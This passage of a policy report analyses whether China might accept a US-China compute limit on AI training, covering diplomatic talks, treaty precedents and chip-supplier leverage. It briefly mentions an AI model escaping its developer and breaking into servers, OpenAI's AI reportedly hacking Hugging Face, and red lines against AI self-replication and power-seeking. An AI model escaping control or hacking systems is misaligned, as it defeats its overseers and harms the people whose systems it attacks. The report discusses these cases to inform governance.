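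Foreign inspections are harder to reconcile with China's stated positions. The Action Plan proposes mutual recognition as part of help for developing countries. This would normally mean that one country accepts another's safety tests, as governments often do for manufactured goods. That could work for comparing finished models, but it would not reveal a secret training run, because a test only covers the model that a developer hands over.

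A dispute over chip sales better indicates how China might react to foreign checks. American rules from January 2026 require certain chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. According to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, this raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. The paper adds that accepting such terms could amount to "recognizing Washington's authority over supply-chain rules". The same fears would apply to the on-chip mechanisms that some verification plans need. They would apply less to mutual inspections, particularly if Chinese engineers helped design the equipment. Mutual inspections would also address the objection to American authority, but not the worry about espionage.

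Of China's stated positions, its objection to denying countries chips conflicts most clearly with a compute limit. The MIRI draft would require Beijing to help enforce a trade ban against governments to which it has promised more access. In the July speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places and new AI cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Arab League. If some WAICO members refused to sign a compute agreement, China would have to choose between the agreement and those promises.

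China objects to "unilateral" coercion and to "exclusive" groups, and it has voted for UN sanctions on North Korea. An agreement open to every country, with UN-approved trade restrictions, would therefore be much easier for Beijing to defend than an American-led supplier coalition. China's position still contains a tension, because the UN could make it legitimate to deny countries compute, but many of its member governments want more. Denial would be unpopular among them, and consensus would probably produce weaker limits.

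China's texts on AI don't discuss using force against violators. The UN Charter generally prohibits force except in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where China has a veto. If China kept to its stated respect for the Charter, it could support action authorised by the Council against an illegal project in a third country, but it could not accept a doctrine that let the United States decide alone when to attack a data centre, especially one in China.

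The MIRI draft's top institution, an Executive Council that begins with the United States and China, would give Beijing more power than almost any UN body could. But it would also look like two large powers writing rules for everyone else, while the 2023 Initiative calls for "equal rules for all countries" and the 2025 Action Plan makes the UN the main channel. Still, China does not insist on working only through the UN. In November Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Beijing could negotiate the main terms with Washington and then ask the UN to endorse them, which would preserve much of its public position.

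### What Chinese experts say about red lines

Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western researchers. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University agreed on several red lines. For example, no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power on its own, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The participants also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability.

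That last request is the closest that prominent Chinese experts have come to calling for the mechanisms a compute limit would need. Registration would inform each government about the largest training runs on its territory, and inspectors would need the same information to enforce a cap. But domestic registration would not itself limit compute or give foreign inspectors access. The statement is also not state policy. Yao, Xue and the others spoke for themselves, although Xue has more official standing than most academics, having chaired a government expert committee on AI governance.

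Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, is closer to the regulators. In an official explainer on Framework 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong calls the new material on extreme dangers one of the most important changes because it brings "existential risks" into policy. Hong's examples are AI that helps to make weapons of mass destruction and AI that becomes uncontrollable. The explainer is evidence that these ideas are respectable inside the Chinese system, though Sheehan and Singer caution that such explainers are an imperfect guide to later regulation.

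Other scholars mainly present the government's case. *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (Liang, 2025), a column for the state news agency Xinhua, describes the Action Plan as reflecting broad international consensus. Liang Zheng teaches at Tsinghua, whose scholars also include signatories of red lines. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan thinks Beijing is willing to discuss AI safety and stable supply chains, but rejects the idea that China should accept chips on Washington's conditions. It is equally suspicious of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan to build "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI rules and spread them worldwide. Its secretary-general, Yao Xu, appeared in a state television programme about Xi's speech, and the centre republished the programme as *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026).

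Liang and Yao Xu have access to state media, which suggests that they stay within limits officials accept, so their articles are a fair guide to the public line. The articles give little indication of what might change that line, because much of the academic debate on AI governance has had little influence on policy, according to Geopolitechs. Experts probably have more influence through technical work. Universities, research laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to Framework 2.0, and ten days after its release the standards committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. If a compute threshold ever enters Chinese rules, it will more likely start in a technical standard than in a diplomatic speech.

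### Whether the concern about safety is sincere

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, doubts that Beijing would accept real limits. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese officials see safety talks as a way to obtain technology and are driven mainly by the fear of falling further behind. The main evidence is a 2024 meeting to which, by McGuire's account, the Americans sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire favours tighter controls and describes the meeting from an American negotiator's perspective. But the published texts are consistent with this account, because China rarely discusses AI governance without also objecting to technology barriers.

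China also aims its language of safety and equality at developing countries. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan describes China as openly trying to recruit friends outside the West. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees WAICO as a rival to Western-led bodies and a way to get poorer countries to use Chinese AI products. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group says that now that China's models are near the frontier, a government that wants to lead on AI has to show that it shares international worries about the technology.

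Framework 2.0 is the best evidence on the other side. It came out at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting where China introduced a different initiative. The first version had already led to technical standards for Chinese companies. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework was mainly for a domestic audience, which makes it more likely to reflect what Chinese officials really think. The Communist Party also has a selfish reason to worry about AI escaping human control, since the party would lose control of it too.

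Events in 2026 seem to have made the worry more concrete. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and Chinese officials at first suspected that this was hype or a pretext for keeping China out. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute reports in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that this scepticism gave way to concern about China's own telecoms and infrastructure. That concern gave Beijing a reason to support rules on misuse and on communication during a crisis.

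Lee's account also shows why officials could be sincerely concerned about AI without supporting a compute limit. Officials who fear that American companies will have powerful hacking tools while China does not may want rules for those tools, but they may also want to build their own. Lee expects Beijing to do both, because it sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead. Fear of terrorists obtaining a dangerous model is a reason for tighter security and restrictions on release. The strongest reason for a training cap would be fear that China's own developers might create something nobody could stop. Arcesati finds it unclear whether Xi meant this. An essay in the party's leading theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to use "control" in a broader sense that included preserving human judgement and power.

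On present evidence, Chinese officials are probably sincerely concerned about several dangers of AI, and they also use safety diplomacy to seek chips and allies. Sheehan and Singer found in 2025 that China still gave development more weight than risk in both words and practice, and the new five-year plan fits that judgement. No official statement or policy yet suggests that this concern extends to stopping Chinese companies from training larger models.

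China could sign an agreement even if its motives were mixed. The MIRI draft offers members easier access to AI chips, which is what McGuire thinks Beijing wants from safety talks. But a government that signed mainly for the chips would need closer inspection than one that signed because it feared the technology.

Domestic rules would be more informative than further speeches, though they can also be ambiguous. Schaefer expects stricter testing of Chinese models before release. Arcesati notes reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some open models, but cannot tell whether the aim is safety or keeping know-how from leaking abroad. A law requiring Chinese developers to register large training runs, as the scientists in Beijing proposed in 2024, would be harder to explain as diplomacy because it would burden Chinese companies whether or not the United States allowed more chip sales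 to them.

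## What US–China talks on AI have produced

American and Chinese officials first met for government talks on AI in May 2024. Since then the two governments have agreed to keep talking, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. By the American account, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in other military decisions. No summit is reported to have discussed a limit on compute.

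### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first meeting, in Geneva, went badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), blames a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. In separate accounts published afterwards, the United States said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and China said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

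McGuire takes the same meeting as evidence that Beijing wanted technology more than safety. MacCarthy and Schonander see a staffing problem, which would be much easier to fix.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought the policy sensible, so the two governments only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. They set up no way to check compliance.

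### Beijing, May 2026

The talks then lapsed until April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. MacCarthy and Schonander call this announcement the turning point. Trump visited Beijing five weeks later, and China announced that one result was an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no time frame. The United States had issued no similar statement by the following week, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis by CSIS, another Washington think tank.

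Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This aim is narrower than a general dialogue, and both governments can pursue it without slowing their own developers. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

The AI dialogue began as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York for economic talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

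In July, MacCarthy and Schonander urged both governments to send technical experts along with senior officials. They were worried by a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's top leaders. Economic officials ended up leading both delegations, and neither Chinese report names any technical experts. This arrangement gives the talks political weight but makes it easier for either side to bargain over AI safety as they would over tariffs.

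Xi visited the White House four days later, and each government then published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the Chinese list, and AI is seventh of its eight items.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
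| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

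The wording is otherwise so similar that negotiators probably drafted it together. The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The dialogue is therefore not specifically about AI that surpasses humans at everything, and its name doesn't mean Washington now sees such systems as a danger. Chinese state media have kept the old term. When Bessent described the dialogue in a November speech, Xinhua reported it as a dialogue on artificial intelligence (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*).

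The incident channel is the most concrete result, but the governments have published almost nothing about how it would work. Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. For example, if an American model escaped its developer and broke into Chinese servers, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the break-in,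 but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

According to the Chinese text, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The Associated Press, in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026), reported no major breakthroughs from the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability more durable.

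Both governments soon signalled that the dialogue should not become the main forum for governing AI worldwide. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, replied that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). A global limit on computing power would have to overcome both objections, because it needs the two powers to agree on rules and then apply them to everyone else.

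### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's September summary had listed neither topic.

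It is unclear whether a separate exchange took place. The governments had announced no date for one by 17 November, and no public account of a session or its participants seems to have appeared since. The two governments may regard the summit as the exchange. The Korea Times suggested in September that the November date referred to the meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, the second round of the dialogue took place between two leaders who also had to discuss trade, Taiwan and drugs, and they probably did not discuss how to test AI models in much detail.

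In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against its safety risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible in principle, because Trump objected to worldwide rules and Xi asked for cooperation between two governments. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account describes no safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on.

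Bessent announced a more specific result on CNBC the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which would leave out many smaller decisions. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control of AI but no agreement on military decisions.

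The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but the public evidence for it is weaker than for the 2024 statement, which both leaders affirmed. Keeping a human "involved" is a looser standard than keeping humans in control, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is still involved. The promise restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit how powerful a model anyone may train. Bessent made the same point when he insisted that it had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

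### How close this comes to a compute limit

The early stages of the MIRI draft consist of declarations and hotlines. The incident channel would count as a hotline once somebody staffs it, and the planned military memorandum could add another. There has been less progress on declarations. Biden and Xi made one about nuclear weapons, and Bessent reports another about military decisions, but the two governments have not jointly declared that superintelligence is dangerous or that they intend to prevent it. No published result of the talks includes a promise to declare AI chips. The record also contains nothing like the draft's later stages, which involve inspectors and limits on training.

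American officials have also rejected the idea behind those later stages. On 8 September, Bessent said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, notes that this could be read hopefully, since Chinese cooperation would remove Bessent's stated reason. But according to The Straits Times, Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A Chinese promise to slow down would not necessarily change that.

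The Chinese side has come slightly closer to discussing limits. Before the New York talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post in which it asked Washington to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and to prove that any rules would bind American companies equally. Many observers read the post as Beijing's conditions. The Center for American Progress also cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Such rules would apply to what a model can do, so they could restrict a dangerous finished model without limiting the compute used to train the next one.

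### What the talks should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay modest. They propose regular contact between specialists in government agencies, who would share methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks:

- attacks on computer systems
- help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- errors that could cripple critical infrastructure

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes a "parallel" approach, in which each government would adopt only the safeguards it wants anyway, without trading concessions. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open models would stay off the agenda. Red lines and release restrictions might follow after the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

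They argue partly against McGuire, who wants safety agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. They also reject industry analyst Paul Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on cyberattacks, biosecurity and military escalation. The September channel falls between the two positions because it is a crisis mechanism but has no published red lines.

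The Center for American Progress considers a purely technical agenda too slow. Its report, published before the New York talks, argues that the two governments should openly discuss pacing AI development because models may soon outstrip people's ability to control them. The report does not expect a treaty or ask the governments to trust each other. A rogue AI built by an American company could still cause chaos across China, so Beijing has reason to ask how Washington plans to control American laboratories.

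The report proposed five results for September, and the governments have delivered one, the emergency channel. They have not published a definition of a genuine security threat, announced a working group on pacing, or promised to publish their research on controlling AI. Publishing that research would be worthwhile even if only one side did it, according to the report, because Chinese developers could build American safety methods into open models used around the world. Trump and Xi also issued no joint statement on losing control of AI, although Xi raised the issue of human control in Shenzhen.

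This record supports MacCarthy and Schonander's prediction about what the governments would accept, but it doesn't show that modest talks lead to limits. Parallel action worked for nuclear launch decisions because neither leader wanted a machine to make them, whatever the other did. But a government that accepted a training cap alone would fall behind, so a cap would have to be the kind of conditional bargain that MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of the talks.

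A technical exchange could still make that bargain more likely if it changed what officials believe about the danger. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials start by briefing their Chinese counterparts on how OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then take questions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls that attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The briefing would also fit MacCarthy and Schonander's agenda, since officials would share information about a specific failure and neither government would have to make a concession.

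## Why a cap set during a US lead looks like permanent inferiority

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a compute limit in the next few years, it would take effect while the United States was ahead. Chinese leaders could see such a proposal as an offer to stop the AI race with China in second place. Better inspections would not resolve that objection, because it concerns the terms of the deal, not whether the United States would comply.

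### The argument step by step

The objection runs as follows:

1. A compute limit fixes some quantity, such as the number of chips a country may own or the size of its training runs.
2. On the day the limit begins, the United States has more of that quantity, or has already got more out of it.
3. While the limit lasts, China cannot close the gap by building more.
4. A country that stays behind in AI will be poorer and, in a war, may be at its rival's mercy.

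The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib conclude that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently second, and that Washington must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. In an earlier article, they argue that second place might be intolerable because AI could give the winner "absolute, unassailable military dominance", so the loser could face annihilation if war broke out.

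Beijing also has historical reasons to distrust the idea. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American researchers and officials first discussed restricting computing hardware to prevent misuse of AI in general, then came to focus on China, which led to the export controls of October 2022. A Chinese official who hears a new proposal to limit chips may well assume it has the same purpose. The column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in Beijing about how Washington and Moscow slowly learned to manage their nuclear rivalry after 1962. The Chinese counterpart replied that this had turned out badly for the Soviets.

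This distrust can exist alongside real concern about AI. A September column in the Jewish World Review cites figures from the research group Concordia AI, which found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The columnist thinks Chinese officials are already convinced that the risks are serious but still need persuading that AI safety isn't another name for holding China back.

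Another article in Lawfare disputes that second place is so dangerous. It argues that military technologies have always spread quickly to countries with the means to build them, and that AI will spread even faster because digital technology is easy to copy. It therefore sees no end point to the AI race and only small, temporary rewards for leading it. This argument is less reassuring about a limit than about a race, because a limit that works would stop the second country from building enough computing power to catch up. "Permanent" is still an exaggeration, since Scher and colleagues want a halt only until developers can build superintelligence safely. But they accept that this could take decades, which is longer than any current Chinese leader will be in office.

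### What a freeze, a cap and a ceiling leave unequal

How much China would sign away depends on the rule. Suppose, for simple arithmetic, that the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million. (The real ratio is probably between 9:1 and 12:1, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.)

| Rule | Largest training run | Capacity to run models | Main sacrifice |
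|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on national stocks | 10:1 in the same time | 10:1 | China gives up its build-up |
| Equal training cap | 1:1 | 10:1 | Both give up large runs |
| Equal ceiling of 1 million | 1:1 | 1:1 | The United States gives up 9 million chips |
| Equal ceiling of 10 million | 1:1 once China has caught up | 1:1 once China has caught up | The United States gives up its lead in chips |

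The inferiority argument applies almost perfectly to a freeze, under which each country could replace worn-out chips but not add to its total. If each country used all its chips at 40% utilisation, the United States could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 35 hours, while China would need 15 days. American armed forces and companies would have larger models than their Chinese counterparts and could run more copies of them.

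An equal training cap would disadvantage China much less. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, China's million chips could finish the largest legal run in 42 minutes, and the United States could finish it in four. That difference hardly matters, and new models in the two countries could be about equally good. The United States would keep two advantages. Under the MIRI draft, the best existing models would stay in use, and most of those are American. The United States could also run ten times as many copies of any model. If each H100-equivalent supported one AI worker, the United States would have 10 million and China 1 million to write software, analyse intelligence or search for flaws in the other's networks. Parrack thinks a ratio of about nine to one is enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker China fields.

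Some caps would widen this gap. Parrack considers a limit on the compute companies use for research, while they continue to run AI for customers. Suppose China put half its chips into research and the United States matched that number. China would have 500,000 chips left for everything else and the United States would have 9.5 million, a ratio of 19:1. The rule would look equal because both countries would have the same amount of compute for research, but it would nearly double the American advantage in AI workers.

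Only an equal ceiling on national stocks removes the difference in chip numbers. If the ceiling were 1 million chips, the United States would have to give up 9 million, which would have cost about $280 billion at the 2025 prices Scher and colleagues use. If it were 10 million, the United States would lose no chips but would have to let China build or buy 9 million more. Under either ceiling, the United States would keep some advantages, including the best existing models and allies with chips of their own.

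None of these rules would restrict the areas in which China leads. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicts that China will do best in applications of AI, because it already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing and in infrastructure such as solar power and high-speed rail. If both countries were limited to today's AI, factories, drones and shipyards would matter more. The fourth step of the argument is also weaker under a training cap. The cap would leave China second, but the military dominance that Goldstein and Salib fear would probably require AI far beyond today's, which the cap is meant to stop anyone from building.

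### What earlier treaties suggest

The best-known unequal limit, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60%. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted because he thought Japan could not afford an arms race with the United States. In return, the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on most of their territories in the western Pacific, which left Japan with the strongest position in its own waters.

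The limits lasted almost 15 years, but many Japanese officers considered the ratio an insult. In 1934 Japan demanded a "common upper limit", which would have given every major navy the same total tonnage. The United States refused, partly because it had two oceans to defend. That December Japan gave notice that it would withdraw, which left it free to build from the end of 1936. Militarists were also gaining power in Tokyo, and Japan had already seized Manchuria, so the ratio wasn't the only reason it left. When the limits ended, American shipyards outbuilt Japan's by a wide margin, as Katō had feared.

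Washington could make a version of the two-ocean argument about AI, because American data centres serve customers across much of the world. But Japan's 1922 decision also shows that a weaker power will sometimes sign an unequal limit if it expects to lose the race and gets some security in exchange. The decision didn't bind later governments that cared more about status.

For years China attacked the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as discriminatory, because it recognises five nuclear powers and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons. But China joined in 1992 as one of the five. The treaty did not limit the size of its arsenal, so the inequality worked in its favour. A seat on the MIRI draft's Executive Council would offer China a similar privilege.

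The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is the closest precedent for an equal training cap. It forbids all nuclear explosions, but the United States had already conducted more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so the Americans kept a large lead in knowledge. China signed on the day the treaty opened, two months after its last announced test. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it can't enter into force without both. China says it has stopped testing, though American officials have questioned whether it has stopped completely.

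China has been least flexible about numerical arms limits. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted it to join nuclear arms talks with Russia. China then had around 300 warheads, while the United States and Russia had around 6,000 each. Fu Cong, then China's chief arms control official and now its ambassador to the UN, replied that China would happily take part if the Americans came down to its level. By 2025 outside estimates put the Chinese arsenal at about 600.

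China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and admits international inspectors under it, so McGuire overstates in the essay for the Council on Foreign Relations when he writes of China's "longstanding refusal" to accept substantive arms control. But China has been much more willing to accept an equal ban than to fix the size of an arsenal that it is still building up. If it treated AI the same way, it would reject a freeze on chips and might consider an equal training cap. These are only a few cases, and nuclear weapons differ from AI. A few hundred warheads can deter an enemy that has thousands, so China could stop nuclear testing while it was behind, but nobody knows whether a tenth as many AI workers as the US has would be enough to defend China in the same way.

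### Terms that would narrow the gap

American politicians have their own objections, and every concession that makes a limit more attractive to Beijing reduces the lead they want to keep. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the conservative Heritage Foundation (2026) advised him to avoid any outcome that would strengthen China's strategic position or reduce American leverage. Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge. Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that Trump, asked about a slowdown that month, also wanted to keep the American lead.

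Equal ceilings are the most obvious example. A low ceiling would force American companies to scrap or hand over most of their chips. If the ceiling were high enough for them to keep their chips, the US would have to let China build up to the same level, and perhaps sell it the chips to do so.

A gentler version is timed convergence, in which the ceilings start out unequal and meet on an agreed date. In the example above, the American stock could stay at 10 million while China's grew by 26% a year, and the two would be level after ten years. Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, includes something similar. The two governments reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% to 35% by 2040 and China's rises from 8% to 20%, which cuts the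 ratio between them from 10:1 to less than 2:1. Neither country has to scrap anything, because total compute grows about 10,000-fold and the American stock becomes more than 4,000 times as large.

Forethought, a research organisation, worries about that growth. Plan A would pause software improvements while chips pile up, so if the deal collapsed, AI systems could improve themselves much faster than they could have without it. Forethought estimates that this self-improvement would be about 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. It leans towards having governments ban new chips and factories first and let software improve slowly. That may be safer, but it would keep the 10:1 ratio and come close to the freeze that China has most reason to reject.

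Plan A's more equal terms would also last only as long as the plan. Each country would place its data centres where the other could destroy them, and would keep some chips in storage in the same proportions as before the plan. Forethought calculates that if each side destroyed the other's data centres, China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

A slow schedule also has a political weakness: China would have to make its concessions at the start and then rely on several future American presidents to let it catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that monitoring can detect a violation but can't give a state a reason to stay in an agreement as relative power changes. Timed convergence is designed to change relative power.

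Governments could also share the AI itself. Plan A would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier. Goldstein and Salib propose that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. A more modest version, under a training cap, would give China access to the best American models that the cap allows. If American companies provided the models over the internet, Washington could cut China off at any time. If they handed over copies instead, China could use them for military work and Washington couldn't get them back. Copies also wouldn't give China any more chips to run them on.

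Equal vetoes would require a smaller concession from the United States, but they would also help China less. Beijing could block changes that favoured Washington, but it would need Washington's consent to raise its own ceiling, so the 10:1 ratio would stay in place unless both governments agreed to change it. Vetoes would help China more if the agreement expired every five years unless both governments renewed it, because Beijing could then let an unfair deal lapse. But a regime that might end every five years would be a poor way to hold back superintelligence for decades.

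The American objection is strongest when applied to a deal that fails. Forethought warns that China could emerge from Plan A with far more compute and up-to-date algorithms, then win a renewed race because of its industrial strength. Forethought thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. It still considers this objection far from decisive, because it expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more sceptical, calling a grand bargain that brings a broad détente in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". It recommends talks limited to the most extreme risks, which would leave the American lead intact.

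### Whether a halt favours the side that is behind

The inferiority argument depends on China having a good chance of catching up without a limit. If China would lose the race anyway, a halt protects it from an outcome worse than second place. Parrack's figures support this reply. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks could make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If that is right and AI takes over more of the research, China will fall further behind each year. It would then do better to stop the race early, for the same reason that Katō accepted the naval ratio.

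Chinese experts sound confident about China's position in AI. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, rejected American calls for a slowdown at a Hong Kong forum on 2 December. "Development is paramount," he said (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). His confidence has some basis. China has overtaken the United States in electric cars, batteries and many other industries where it once lagged. It can also learn from whoever is in front, so it can stay fairly close behind the Americans while they race. For the same reason, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect an American slowdown to slow China too.

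A simple model shows how these beliefs affect the chance of a deal. Let r be the probability that China would win an unrestricted race if it ended safely, and q the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both countries. Winning is worth 1, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. A deal gives China a share s of the benefits and leaves the United States with 1 − s. China prefers the deal when

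s > (1 − q) × r

and the United States prefers it when

1 − s > (1 − q) × (1 − r)

Suppose both governments put China's chance of winning at 30%. If they see no danger (q = 0), China wants a share of more than 30% and the United States wants to give it less than 30%, so no terms suit both. If they put the danger at 10%, China will accept anything above 27%, and the United States can offer anything below 37%. When the governments agree on the odds, the width of the range of acceptable terms equals q. The American complaint that every concession gives away a lead is therefore correct if the race is safe, but in a dangerous race Washington can give up part of its lead and still be better off.

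If the two governments disagree about who is winning, there may again be no deal that both would accept. Suppose Beijing thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, while Washington puts Beijing's chance at only 20%. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, China would hold out for more than 54% of the benefits and the United States would offer less than 28%. Goldstein and Salib's trade threat could help by making Beijing less confident. A government that fears total defeat more than it wants victory would also settle for less than the formula implies. Otherwise, both governments would have to put the risk of catastrophe above about 29% before they could agree on terms. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, which would not be enough.

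## Binding China through a coalition of chip suppliers

If the United States and China can't agree on terms, the countries that make chips could try to impose some. A supplier coalition would sell AI chips and chipmaking tools only to countries that accepted its conditions. Other countries would have only the chips they already own and any they could make themselves.

China could help found a coalition of chip suppliers and enforce its rules on everyone else, as the MIRI draft describes. Alternatively, the other suppliers could form a coalition without China and use similar controls to hold it back. Most of what governments have built so far is directed against China.

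### What each supplier could cut off

The United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, according to *Beyond Chips*, a review of export controls by the American Action Forum, a US think tank. The five largest toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. TSMC is in Taiwan, and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are in South Korea and the United States. Together, the governments of these five places could block almost any foreign input that a leading AI chip needs.

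The delay before China felt a cut-off would depend on the input. Chemicals run out, while machines keep working until something breaks.

| Government | Firms | What it could stop | When China would probably feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML | New lithography machines | Over years, as planned factories open late or not at all |
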